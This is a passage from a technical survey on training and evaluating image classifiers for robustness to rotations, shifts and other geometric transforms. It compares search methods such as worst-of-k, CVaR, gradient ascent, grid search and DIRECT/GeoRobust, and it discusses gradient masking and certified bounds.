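Random draws don't use the results of earlier searches. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, tried to improve on them with a simple evolutionary search that stores the worst transform found so far for each training image. On the next pass through the data, the search samples near that transform and replaces it if it finds a worse one. It widens its steps after a success and narrows them after a failure.

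On MNIST with rotation and two shifts, training with worst-of-10 gave a grid accuracy of 87.16%, about the same as the 86.24% from evolutionary search with ten forward passes per image. Fifty passes raised the evolutionary result to 90.08% but made training take about five times as long. Barbany Mayor didn't train a worst-of-50 model, so the improvement may come from the larger search budget rather than the memory.

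He then added shear, which slants the image, and separate horizontal and vertical scaling, for six parameters in all. The model trained with worst-of-10 classified 75.91% of test images correctly under an attack with ten random draws, but only 39.58% under an attack with a hundred. Fooling transformations that are rare for a given image could explain this drop. If 2% of transformations fool the model on an image, ten random draws miss all of them 82% of the time, but a hundred draws do so only 13% of the time. A thousand draws might lower the accuracy much further.

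Evolutionary search didn't solve the problem. Two of three training runs came close to worst-of-10, with 71.41% accuracy under ten draws and 33.16% under a hundred, but the third did much worse. Barbany Mayor also tried CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which parameters to vary together. None of his four versions trained a usable model, and two stayed at 9.80% accuracy, about the same as guessing. He suggests that twelve forward passes per training step were too few for CMA-ES to learn how the parameters are related.

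### Aiming between the mean and the maximum

If a small k trains against a high quantile anyway, one could make the quantile the goal. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that most people probably want something between the two extremes. An average can hide a small region of high loss, while a maximum can depend on a perturbation so rare that it would practically never occur. They propose the q-norm of the loss over the perturbation set:

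$$\lVert L \rVert_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta, T(x,\delta), y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

The q-norm is the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as q grows. For an image whose loss is 2.5 on 1% of the set and 0.1 everywhere else, the q-norm is 0.12 at q = 1, 1.58 at q = 10 and 2.39 at q = 100.

Random sampling can miss the highest losses when estimating a high q-norm, just as it can when searching for the maximum. A hundred random draws have a 37% chance of missing the 1% region, in which case the estimate is 0.1 for every q. Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling, which starts with uniform draws, gradually shifts towards settings with higher losses, and takes the geometric mean of the losses found along the way. They tested it on CIFAR10 with flips, crops, small rotations and changes of scale. For a standard model at q = 1,000, random sampling gave 3.87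 and path sampling gave 4.89, while the highest losses found during the search averaged 5.63. Both methods used 500 samples per image, but path sampling took twenty steps to produce each sample, so its search was much larger.

The amount of computation matters more in training. Rice and colleagues trained MNIST models with path sampling but found the computation difficult to manage on CIFAR10, and they left open how best to estimate the q-norm during training. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) applies a sampled q-norm across training inputs. This avoids an explicit search for bad cases, but the estimate is biased and converges slowly.

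Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that a value of q has no clear meaning for a user. They set a tolerance ρ instead and minimize the loss level that at most a fraction ρ of perturbations exceed. With ρ = 1%, the model should handle 99% of perturbations. This quantile is awkward to optimize, so their algorithm minimizes an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ:

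$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\; \alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\max(L - \alpha,\, 0)\big]$$

For each image, the algorithm draws M perturbations and adjusts the threshold α until about a fraction ρ of the losses are above it. It then updates the weights using only the losses above α. If ρ is 1/M, it uses only the highest loss, which is worst-of-M training.

Robey and colleagues' case for tolerating rare failures is that guarding against the last few perturbations costs a great deal of accuracy. They prove this for a linear classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions. For any fixed ρ above zero, the accuracy cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but at ρ = 0 it doesn't vanish. Their CIFAR10 experiments used pixel-norm perturbations:

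| Training | Unchanged images | Images right under at least 99% of random perturbations | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with gradient ascent | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

CVaR training kept nearly all of the standard model's accuracy and had the best score under random perturbations, but it did even worse than standard training under the gradient attack. The model could classify most images correctly under 99% of perturbations, but an attacker could still fool it on almost all of those images.

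Some of the argument for a tolerance weakens when the perturbation set has few parameters. The loss of accuracy in the theorem shrinks because d is large, and that benefit is missing with only three parameters. If only the angle varies, between −30° and +30°, a tolerance of 1% lets the model fail across 0.6° of rotation. An attacker who tries 299 random angles has a 95% chance of hitting that band. The same failure can happen without an attacker, since a camera mounted at a bad angle would photograph everything at that angle. A tolerance makes more sense when each input gets a fresh random perturbation and an occasional error does little harm.

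Later comparisons are less favourable to CVaR than the table above. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models across seven datasets. In most cases, training against gradient attacks improved accuracy under random perturbations more than methods designed for random perturbations did, and it improved worst-case accuracy too. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unchanged images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that training on random perturbations leaves worst-case robustness near zero, and that CVaR-type methods have struggled to match adversarial training in worst-case robustness.

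Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, compared CVaR with active search on computer-generated scenes controlled by 13 to 69 parameters, such as lighting, furniture layout and human pose. They ran several CMA-ES searches alongside training, mixed the scenes these proposed with random ones, and regularly restarted the weakest searches. Unlike Barbany Mayor, who ran one search per image, they shared the searches across the whole of training and trained on every scene they rendered. They then attacked the finished models with a total of 50 million queries. Averaged across tasks, the worst error with active search was 3.15 times lower than with uniform random training, and 2.63 times lower than with the better of CVaR and another method that gives more weight to high-loss random scenes. They measured the worst case over all possible scenes, not over versions of one image,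 so the ratios don't carry over directly to worst-of-k. But giving more weight to the worst random draws can't help with a failure that doesn't occur in any of the draws.

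## How a weak attack overstates robustness

Two attacks on the same model can give accuracies twenty points apart. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network using gradient ascent over rotations and shifts as the inner solver. The network classified 91.83% of the test images correctly with no attack, 89.87% under the same kind of gradient attack, and 69.74% under the 775-point grid. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, a network trained the same way classified 65.56% correctly under the gradient attack and 37.87% under the grid.

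A weak attack can also rank models in the wrong order. The table compares three CIFAR10 networks, all trained with gradient ascent as the inner solver. The last also used logit pairing, a version of the squared-distance regularizer in which the search maximizes the ordinary loss.

| Training images | Unchanged images | Gradient attack | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed only | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% |
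| Changed and unchanged | 92.19% | 88.84% | 64.26% |
| Changed and unchanged, with logit pairing | 89.70% | 88.15% | 77.72% |

The network with logit pairing scores lowest under the gradient attack but highest under the grid, where it leads by eight points. On CIFAR-100, it outscores the network trained only on changed images by half a point under the gradient attack and by almost fifteen points under the grid.

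### A poor attack that trains well

Since gradient ascent attacks rotations so badly, one would expect it to be a bad inner solver for training too. Without a regularizer, it did trail worst-of-10. With one, the order reversed, as these grid accuracies show:

| Dataset | Regularizer | Trained with worst-of-10 | Trained with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | None | 71.17% | 69.74% |
| CIFAR10 | KL | 77.34% | 78.89% |
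| CIFAR10 | Logit pairing | 75.89% | 77.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 38.21% | 37.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit pairing | 49.30% | 52.58% |
| SVHN | None | 90.35% | 87.29% |
| SVHN | KL | 92.27% | 92.62% |

A variant of the KL method that used gradient ascent to maximize the ordinary loss instead of the KL divergence reached 78.93% grid accuracy on CIFAR10, the highest of any single network that Yang and colleagues trained on that dataset. The advantage was much smaller on SVHN, where a version of worst-of-10 had the best score, 92.71%.

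Yang and colleagues tested whether gradient ascent did better simply because it searched more. They raised the number of random draws to twenty, which took about as much training time as gradient ascent. On CIFAR10, gradient ascent still did better with both regularizers. With logit pairing, twenty draws gave a grid accuracy of 76.72%.

Tuning on the test set could also have contributed to the three-point gap on CIFAR-100. But the regularizers were tuned for both solvers, and the gap is about ten times the standard errors, so tuning probably doesn't account for all of it.

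The size of the gradient steps suggests another explanation. The training attack took five steps from a random start, with step sizes of 0.3 for the angle and 0.03 for each shift. If these are in degrees and pixels, the attack moved at most 1.5° and 0.15 pixels along each axis from that start, so it searched little of the perturbation set beyond one random setting.

That may be enough for training. Training used each CIFAR10 image about 100 times, each time from a new random start, so the starts covered much of the set. Each nudge then moved in the direction that raised the loss fastest, and the regularizer penalized the resulting change in the prediction. Together they would flatten the loss around many angles. But an attack on a finished model has to find a particular failure, often from a single start, and a nudge of 1.5° can't reach one that is ten degrees away.

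This account fits the numbers but is still a conjecture. A direct test would keep the random starts fixed and replace the uphill nudges with random nudges of the same size. If grid accuracy stayed the same, the gradient would not be the reason.

### Failed searches and reshaped losses

The gap between the gradient attack and the grid could have two causes. The loss may have many peaks regardless of the training method, so gradient ascent misses failures that were always there. Or training against gradient ascent may have reshaped the loss so that this particular solver gets stuck. Researchers call the second problem gradient masking, where the failures remain but the gradients no longer point towards them.

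Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network on random rotations and shifts, but never on the gradient attack. It scored 85.92% under gradient ascent and about 59% under the grid, a gap of about 27 points. The gap was 20 points for Yang and colleagues' network, which did train on the gradient attack. A failed search is therefore enough to explain a gap of that size. The networks differ, so the comparison can't rule out some masking in Yang and colleagues' network as well. Tracking both scores during training would test for masking more directly, because masking should make the gap widen.

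The remedy depends on the cause. If the search failed, the evaluation needs a better solver. If training has masked the gradients, the training needs to change too, because its inner solver no longer finds hard examples.

A standard test for gradient masking doesn't work well for these perturbations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise running gradient-free attacks alongside gradient-based ones. They take it as strong evidence of masking if the gradient-free attack does better, because gradients give an attacker extra information. That is reasonable for pixel-norm balls, but with rotations, ten random draws beat gradient ascent even on ordinary networks with no defence, so the same result is weak evidence of masking.

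### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

Most of what researchers know about masking comes from pixel-norm perturbations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts how Athalye and colleagues showed that some defences only concealed their gradients, and how Croce and Hein then introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks under which many seemingly reliable models scored much lower. Masking can even arise without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot classifiers so confident that rounding errors turned their gradients to zero.

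A defence can still be robust when its gradients are hard for an attacker to use. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, did well at first, but its accuracy collapsed under attacks that used substitute gradients or no gradients. Defences that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks.

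The most severe form of the problem is catastrophic overfitting, which mainly affects training with a single gradient step as the inner solver. One step takes much less compute than ten, but partway through training the model may lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a CIFAR10 network whose accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data.

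Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, which wrongly suggested that the model had become more robust.

The training loss did not show the collapse either. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and measured the loss along a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the line, although robustness fell by about 70%. Minimizing the training loss therefore barely pushed the weights back toward the average.

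Earlier fixes mostly changed the attack or the loss. *SORA* (2026) lists random starting points, a penalty that keeps gradients aligned across the perturbation set, and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan instead replaces the weights with their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images drops under a ten-step attack. With this fix, a training method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR10 runs no longer collapsed. The fix requires a stronger attack than the one used in training, because the training attack can't detect the collapse. It also fails for the simplest single-step training, where the average drifts too.

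Using more steps in training doesn't remove the risk. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a popular method whose loss has the same form as Yang and colleagues' KL regularizer. They compared two CIFAR-100 training runs that differed only in their random seed:

| Training run | Ten-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
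| Regular | 24.41% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 10.42% |

Anyone using the ten-step attack to choose between these models would have picked the one that was half as robust. At these settings, seven of ten runs were unstable. No runs were unstable when the batch size was doubled, and all ten were when it was halved. Some unstable runs later recovered on their own.

Li and colleagues also note that researchers had abandoned logit pairing for pixel-norm perturbations because it could cause gradient masking. Masking would not explain Yang and colleagues' gains with logit pairing, because those gains are in grid accuracy and a grid search doesn't use gradients.

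To detect masking, Li and colleagues use a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For a perturbation δ′ at which an attack has stopped, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(\delta') = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \big\langle \delta - \delta',\; \nabla_\delta L(\delta') \big\rangle$$

This is the largest further rise in the loss that the slope at δ′ predicts anywhere in the set. A value near zero means the attack has converged, while a high value means it stopped too early or the loss is very jagged.

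For rotations, a value near zero is much less reassuring, because FOSC is also zero at a smooth, low local maximum and on a flat region. FOSC can reveal that an attack stopped before reaching a maximum, but not that it reached a local maximum below the worst case.

Catastrophic overfitting may be less of a threat when the inner solver draws a few parameters at random. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a model learns a special response to a hidden trigger. A network could learn to recognise the pattern that a single gradient step leaves across thousands of pixels, but a random rotation leaves no such pattern. A model can still overfit to a solver that keeps returning the same peak, as can happen with camera viewpoints.

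### Recent tests with geometric and scene changes

Researchers still rarely re-evaluate defences against geometric or semantic changes, compared with defences against perturbations in pixel-norm balls. Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of search matters.

Theau and Ducoffe measured how far the camera had to roll before their aircraft-landing system failed on 90% of images. With a global search, about 15° was enough when the aircraft was within 2,600 metres of the runway, and about 30° at longer distances. With the gradient attack, the failure rate in most distance groups stayed below 90% up to the experiment's 45° limit. A failed attack does not guarantee robustness, although they describe the region up to this limit as one of guaranteed robustness when attacks fail there. Their global search found failures at much smaller angles.

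Part of the difficulty may come from how they scored complete failures. If the network failed to detect the runway, they set the position error to 5,000 metres. The error therefore jumps at the angle where detection fails, and the gradient just before that angle does not reflect the jump.

Nugent and Deng deliberately used different searches for evaluation than for training. The training searches used small groups of candidates and adjusted the spread of each scene parameter separately. The evaluation used two million queries per model, half for a method that divides up the whole parameter space and half for a larger evolutionary search that could learn which parameters to vary together. They then tested each model on the worst scenes found for all the others.

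That last step changed the results most on a task with 69 parameters, marking the pixels that belong to chairs. Scenes from other models raised the worst error by a factor of 2.65 for the models trained with active search, and by at most 1.58 for the rest. Each model's own search had missed serious failures, and more of them in the better-trained models. The advantage of active search over the best alternative shrank from a factor of 4.95 to 2.74. On a human-pose task it grew from 1.22 to 1.71, so a weak evaluation can either overstate or understate the advantage.

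The transform can also hide failures. In an early version of a simpler chair task, moving an object slightly also changed its colour seemingly at random, which made the loss erratic. For models trained with active search, searching each one separately found an average worst error of 0.17, while scenes found by searching other models produced 1.66. After Nugent and Deng gave colour its own parameters, the two figures were 0.64 and 0.72. The early 0.17 was lower because the space was harder to search, not because the models were safer.

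### An evaluation protocol

A sound evaluation starts with a solver that differs from the training solver and searches harder. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model may have overfitted to its training attack, even if that attack was once the strongest available. A harder search is usually feasible. Training with worst-of-10 for 100 epochs uses 1,000 forward passes per image, which is more than a 775-point grid needs.

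Using several different solvers is better than using one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that running close relatives of the same gradient attack rarely changes the result. A useful set for a few parameters would include random draws, a grid or another global search, and gradient ascent from the worst settings these find. Random draws are useful even alongside far more sophisticated methods. On their simpler chair task, Nugent and Deng ran a million-query evolutionary search against SAM 3, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images. The worst error the search found was 2.98, but a set of 65,536 random scenes contained one with an error of 3.29.

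The evaluation should then take the worst result for each input, not the lowest overall score of any solver. With n inputs and a set S of solvers, the accuracy to report is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{s \in S}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i, \delta_{i,s})) = y_i\big]$$

where δ with subscripts i and s is the perturbation that solver s finds for input i, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one solver fools the model on 20 of 100 images, another on 25, and 10 of these images are the same. The separate accuracies are 80% and 75%, but the model has failed on 35 images, so A is 65%.

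Solvers that begin at random should run several times on each input. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starts have worked well for pixel-norm attacks, but that may be too few for rotations. In the invented example with a high peak at 18°, a tenth of the starting angles led to that peak, so ten starts would find it only 65% of the time, and 29 starts would be needed for a 95% chance. Trying 39 random angles would give the same 95% chance and probably take less computation, because each start needs several gradient steps.

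The candidates should also include the unchanged input, so that a model cannot score higher under attack than without one, as the ImageNet model did.

The attack also needs testing. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on a model known to be fragile. Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR10 network would work, since it gets almost no images right under the grid. A larger perturbation set should never make a model look more robust, and more steps should not make an attack weaker. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found that in the published evaluation of a defence called Sabre, accuracy was higher after 100 gradient steps than after one.

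*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with paraphrased text, recommends reporting every failed attack with the search that produced it. For parametric changes, this means giving the perturbation set, how the transform fills empty corners, the solvers, the number of starts and the queries per input. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a score of 70% came from ten queries per input or ten thousand.

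### What a flat curve does not prove

The remaining check is to plot accuracy against the search budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the steps to see whether the attack finds anything new. If the curve is still falling, the budget was too small, but a flat curve shows only that more of the same search isn't helping.

A search can level off because it is stuck. When Theau and Ducoffe allowed rotations of up to 10° and moderate changes in contrast, the median error under their gradient attack settled at about 500 metres. They count an error of 1,000 metres as a failure, so the system looked fairly safe. But under the global search, the error passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

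Random search doesn't get stuck, but the accuracy it measures can stay nearly flat over many draws before it falls. Suppose a model fails on 20% of images, each on 0.1% of the perturbation set, and classifies everything else correctly. Its robust accuracy is 80%. Doubling the budget from 10 random draws to 20 lowers the measured accuracy by 0.2 points, from 99.8% to 99.6%, which looks like a plateau. Doubling it from 500 to 1,000 lowers it by 4.8 points, from 92.1% to 87.4%.

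When failures are rarer, the plateau can continue past any practical search budget. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, for which a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Nugent and Deng found a similar problem on their simpler chair task. For models with ordinary random training, the highest error among 65,536 random scenes averaged 0.004, while active search found errors averaging 4.77, more than a thousand times higher. Agreement between several different solvers makes a missed failure less likely, but ruling one out requires a certified bound, which also covers settings that no solver tried.

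## Grid search, the points it misses, and global search with bounds

A grid search can give a certified bound if there is a limit on how fast the loss changes between grid points. Without that limit, the loss could be arbitrarily high between the points.

### How far the loss can rise between grid points

Suppose the loss changes by at most K for each unit of distance in the perturbation parameters. Mathematicians call K a Lipschitz constant. Let h be the largest distance from any allowed setting to its nearest grid point. The worst setting then has a grid point within h of it, and the loss there is lower by at most K × h. The highest loss on the grid is at least as high as the loss at that point, so

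$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\delta) \;\le\; \max_{g \in \text{grid}} L(g) + K h$$

Degrees and pixels have no common unit, so it is easier to give each parameter its own constant and add up the contributions. In the 775-point grid, the angles are 2° apart and the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small datasets. No setting is more than 1° and 0.75 pixels per shift away from a grid point, which gives

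$$\text{gap} \;\le\; 1 \cdot K_{\varphi} + 0.75\,K_u + 0.75\,K_v$$

The high peak in the invented example at the start rose by 0.8 per degree. If the loss could also change by 0.8 per pixel, the gap would be 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.0. Even if the loss never exceeded 0.1 on the grid, the true maximum could be 2.1, above the 0.69 at which that classifier misclassifies the image. Spacing the points four times as closely would reduce the gap to 0.5, which would be enough to prove the image safe, but the grid would need 17 × 17 × 121 = 34,969 points.

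The 775-point grid is coarser in its shifts than in its angles. An angle can be at most 1° from the nearest one on the grid, and turning a 32-pixel image by 1° moves its corners by about 0.4 pixels. A shift can be off by 0.75 pixels in both directions, or 1.06 pixels diagonally. Extra grid points would therefore probably help more if they were added to the shifts.

The cost rises quickly with the number of parameters. With d parameters, each with a range of width w and the same constant K, a grid that guarantees a gap of at most ε needs about

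$$N \approx \left(\frac{d\,K\,w}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

points. If one parameter needs 5 points, three need 3,375 and six need 729 million. Each added parameter adds another dimension to the grid and also widens the gap, so the spacing has to shrink as well.

Computing the smallest valid constant K for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice, researchers either refine the grid and see what changes, or look for a bound that doesn't need the network's own constant.

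### A grid ten times as large

Yang and colleagues used a finer grid for some of their models, with 10 values for each shift and 75 angles, or 7,500 settings in all. If the values are evenly spaced, the largest distance to the nearest grid value falls from 0.75 to 0.33 pixels for each shift and from 1° to 0.41° for the angle. All the models in the table were trained with worst-of-10.

| Training images | CIFAR10, 775 points | CIFAR10, 7,500 points | CIFAR-100, 775 points | CIFAR-100, 7,500 points |
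|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed only | 70.35% | 68.28% | 38.21% | 36.04% |
| Changed and unchanged | 68.14% | 65.69% | 35.93% | 33.62% |
| Changed and unchanged, with logit pairing | 75.89% | 74.58% | 49.30% | 47.95% |

On SVHN, the finer grid lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Yang and colleagues considered these reductions minor and kept the coarser grid to save computation. The coarser grid is reasonable for ranking training methods, since the finer grid did not change their order and the differences between methods are mostly larger than the drops. It is less reliable for measuring robust accuracy, because a drop of two points is little guide to how far a still finer grid would lower it.

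Logit pairing also reduced the drop. Yang and colleagues plotted the angles at which their models misclassified 100 CIFAR10 images. The failures of the model in the second row were more fragmented than those of the other two, and that model also lost the most accuracy on all three datasets. A coarse grid therefore probably overstates the robustness of models whose failures come in narrow, scattered bands.

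The finer grid doesn't contain the coarser one. With even spacing, they share only 12 settings, and the finer grid leaves out the unchanged image because ten evenly spaced shifts don't include zero. Counting an image as a failure if either grid makes the model misclassify it could lower the accuracies further with almost no extra computation.

### Listing every distinct image

Some transforms can produce only finitely many images, so checking all of them leaves no gaps. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in its VeriVis method. The method's rotation moves each pixel and rounds its new position to the nearest whole pixel, so most tiny changes in the angle leave the rotated image unchanged.

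During a rotation, each pixel moves along a circle around the centre. Its rounded position changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns of pixels. VeriVis computes the angle of every such crossing for every pixel and merges the angles into one sorted list. It tests one image for each angle, because no new image can appear between neighbouring angles.

The table gives the largest number of settings VeriVis needs for a 224-by-224 image, and its average time per image on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier.

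| Transform | Range | Settings to check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±100 levels out of 255 | 200 | 5 s |
| Shift | ±10 pixels | 400 | 9 s |
| Rotation | ±2° | 95,496 | 12 min |
| Scale | ±1% | 244,036 | 30 min |
| Shear | ±1% | 250,000 | 31 min |

The number of rotations grows roughly with the cube of the image's width, reaching 225,552 for 299-by-299 images. Widening the range to ±30° would multiply the number by about 15, to 1.4 million for the smaller images. Combining transforms multiplies their counts, so ±2° of rotation with the 400 shifts would take 38 million queries.

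The method needs only the model's outputs, so Pei and colleagues could also run it on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and others. They report that it found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient attack on brightness. That ratio is hard to interpret because VeriVis counts every failing setting, while an attack succeeds once it finds one.

The proof depends on rounding positions to whole pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which Yang and colleagues and most later studies use, changes each pixel's brightness continuously with the angle. Even when brightness is rounded to 256 levels, interpolation can produce far more distinct images than rounding positions does, so VeriVis's lists don't cover it. Michaeli and Soudry's exact figures also depended on allowing only whole-pixel shifts.

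### Dividing the box with DIRECT

A grid samples unpromising regions as densely as promising ones. DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"), an algorithm from 1993, concentrates its queries on promising regions without needing to know the Lipschitz constant K. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts DIRECT to rotations, shifts and scaling in a tool called GeoRobust.

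The algorithm first rescales the perturbation set to a box with sides of length one and queries the centre, which in GeoRobust is the unchanged image. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select the cells that might contain the highest loss. At the start, the whole box is the only cell.
2. In each selected cell, query two new points along every longest side, a third of the side's length either way from the centre.
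3. Cut the cell into thirds along those sides, so that each queried point is the centre of a new cell. The points with the worst results for the model get the larger cells.
4. Stop when the budget runs out or the remaining candidates have reached a depth limit, a smallest size below which the algorithm doesn't cut.

Cutting into thirds keeps the old centre as the centre of the middle piece, so no query goes to waste.

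The loss in a cell is at most the loss at its centre plus K times half the cell's longest side. If K were known, the best cell to divide would be the one with the highest limit. DIRECT doesn't need to know K because it selects every cell that would have the highest limit for some value of K. A small K favours cells with a high loss at the centre, and a large K favours big cells that the search has hardly explored. DIRECT also skips cells whose possible improvement is negligible.

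On the invented example with one angle, where the highest loss is 2.5 at 18°, the search goes like this:

| Round | Angles queried | Highest loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 0.40 |
| 1 | −20°, 20° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 13.3°, 26.7° | 0.90 |
| 3 | −6.7°, 6.7°, 17.8°, 22.2° | 2.32 |

Before round 3, the cell around 0° has a loss of 0.4 at its centre and reaches 10° either way. The cell around 20° has a loss of 0.9 at its centre and reaches 3.3° either way. Their limits are 0.4 + 10K and 0.9 + 3.3K, which are equal at K = 0.075 per degree. The cell around 20° has the higher limit below that value and the cell around 0° has the higher limit above it, so DIRECT divides both. It does not divide the cell around −20° in this round, because that cell is as large as the one around 0° and has a lower loss.

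By chance, 20° lies on the side of the narrow peak. If the peak had been two degrees further left, the query at 20° would have fallen in a flat region, and the search would have needed more rounds.

GeoRobust's main change to DIRECT is to select several cells of each size per round. Standard DIRECT selects at most one, apart from ties, to save queries. GeoRobust selects more because a graphics processor can evaluate a batch of images almost as quickly as a single one. This uses more queries but needs fewer rounds.

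### What the convergence bound guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that rotation, shifting and scaling with bilinear interpolation have a finite Lipschitz constant. If the network has one too, so does the loss. After T rounds with n parameters, the highest loss found then satisfies

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\delta) - L_{\text{found}} \;<\; K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}$$

where K now measures the change in loss per full width of a parameter's range. The proof relies on the algorithm always dividing at least one of the largest remaining cells, so no region stays unexplored forever.

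With four parameters and 150 rounds, the limit Wang and colleagues used on ImageNet, the right-hand side is 0.29K. Under the theorem, the search could still miss the maximum by more than a quarter of the largest change the loss could make across one parameter's range. Reducing the possible error to 0.01K would take about 100 million rounds. In the worst case, DIRECT has to divide the whole box down to its depth limit, which makes it a grid search. With four parameters and six cuts per side, that grid has 3²⁴ points, or about 280 billion.

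Experience with several parameters is mixed. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation*, used DIRECT to fit camera positions and similar quantities to noisy data. They found it very efficient with one parameter, but with two or more it was as slow as plain branch-and-bound, which discards a region once a bound shows that it can't contain the best solution. They therefore use DIRECT for one parameter and branch-and-bound for the rest. They also found that DIRECT can fail when the function has no finite Lipschitz constant. The position error in Theau and Ducoffe's aircraft-landing tests has no such constant because it jumps suddenly.

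### GeoRobust on ImageNet

The theorem guarantees little at practical budgets, so the case for GeoRobust rests on its experimental results. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on unchanged ImageNet images. The attack could rotate an image by up to 20°, shift it by up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and change its scale by up to 10%.

| Search | Accuracy | Queries per image | Time per image |
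|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRobust | 46% | 1,295 on average | 4.5 s |
| Random draws | 49% | 8,000 | 19.1 s |
| Grid | 46% | 100,000 | 251.3 s |

GeoRobust matched the grid with about 1/77 as many queries. The random draws came within three percentage points of the grid, and for rotation alone all three methods gave 58%. By the formula for random draws, 8,000 draws have a 95% chance of finding a failure region that covers at least 0.04% of the perturbation set, so the images where only the grid found a failure probably had very small failure regions.

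Wang and colleagues label all three accuracies "verified", but random draws and grid points can only show that an image is not robust. For GeoRobust, they define an image as verified when an estimated bound on its worst-case loss shows that the model still classifies it correctly. If the 46% follows that definition, it may exclude some images because their bounds were too loose, even though GeoRobust found no failure in them.

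A benchmark of 18 ImageNet classifiers with the same limits gives the two measures separately. ResNet-50 classified 54.00% of images correctly at the worst setting GeoRobust found, and 31.12% passed the estimated bound. For Swin, a transformer, the figures were 34.60% and 13.20%. The largest version of BEiT, another transformer, did best, with 65.60% and 58.20%. For images counted in the first figure but not the second, the search found no failure, but the estimated bound did not rule one out.

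### Why "verified" needs care

GeoRobust estimates K from its own queries. It takes the steepest slope it has observed between queried points, multiplies it by the size of the cell with the highest loss, and adds the result to the loss at that cell's centre. (Wang and colleagues write all this as a minimization of the correct class's lead over its closest rival, which comes to the same thing.)

The steepest observed slope can be far below K, because the slope between two points is an average over the distance between them and isn't affected by a narrow peak that lies between them. In the invented example, the five grid points were 15° apart and had losses of 0.1, 0.475, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The steepest slope between neighbours is 0.025 per degree, but the true maximum is 0.8. The highest loss on the grid is 0.475, at −15°, and no angle in that cell is more than 7.5° from its centre. The estimated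 bound is therefore 0.475 + 7.5 × 0.025 = 0.66, just under the 0.69 at which the classifier goes wrong. Under the same rule, this image would count as verified, although the classifier fails at 18°.

The estimate also covers only the cell with the highest loss so far. Wang and colleagues say their bound holds as long as that cell contains the true worst case. There is no way to know this in advance, so a sound bound would have to account for every cell, including large ones queried only at their center.

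In all five one-parameter tests on MNIST and CIFAR10, the share of images that GeoRobust verified equaled the accuracy under a 2,000-point grid. The estimate is therefore probably good when queries are dense, but it is not a sound bound.

### Bounding the pixels before the network

Sound methods apply the Lipschitz argument to the transform, whose slope they can bound. A network's slope is hard to compute, but a pixel's brightness under rotation follows a known formula. A pixel 10 pixels from the centre moves about 0.17 pixels per degree, and the differences between neighbouring pixels limit how fast interpolation can change its brightness.

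DeepG, a method from 2019, uses this to enclose all the images that a range of angles can produce. As Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe it, the method computes a straight line below each pixel's brightness curve and another above it:

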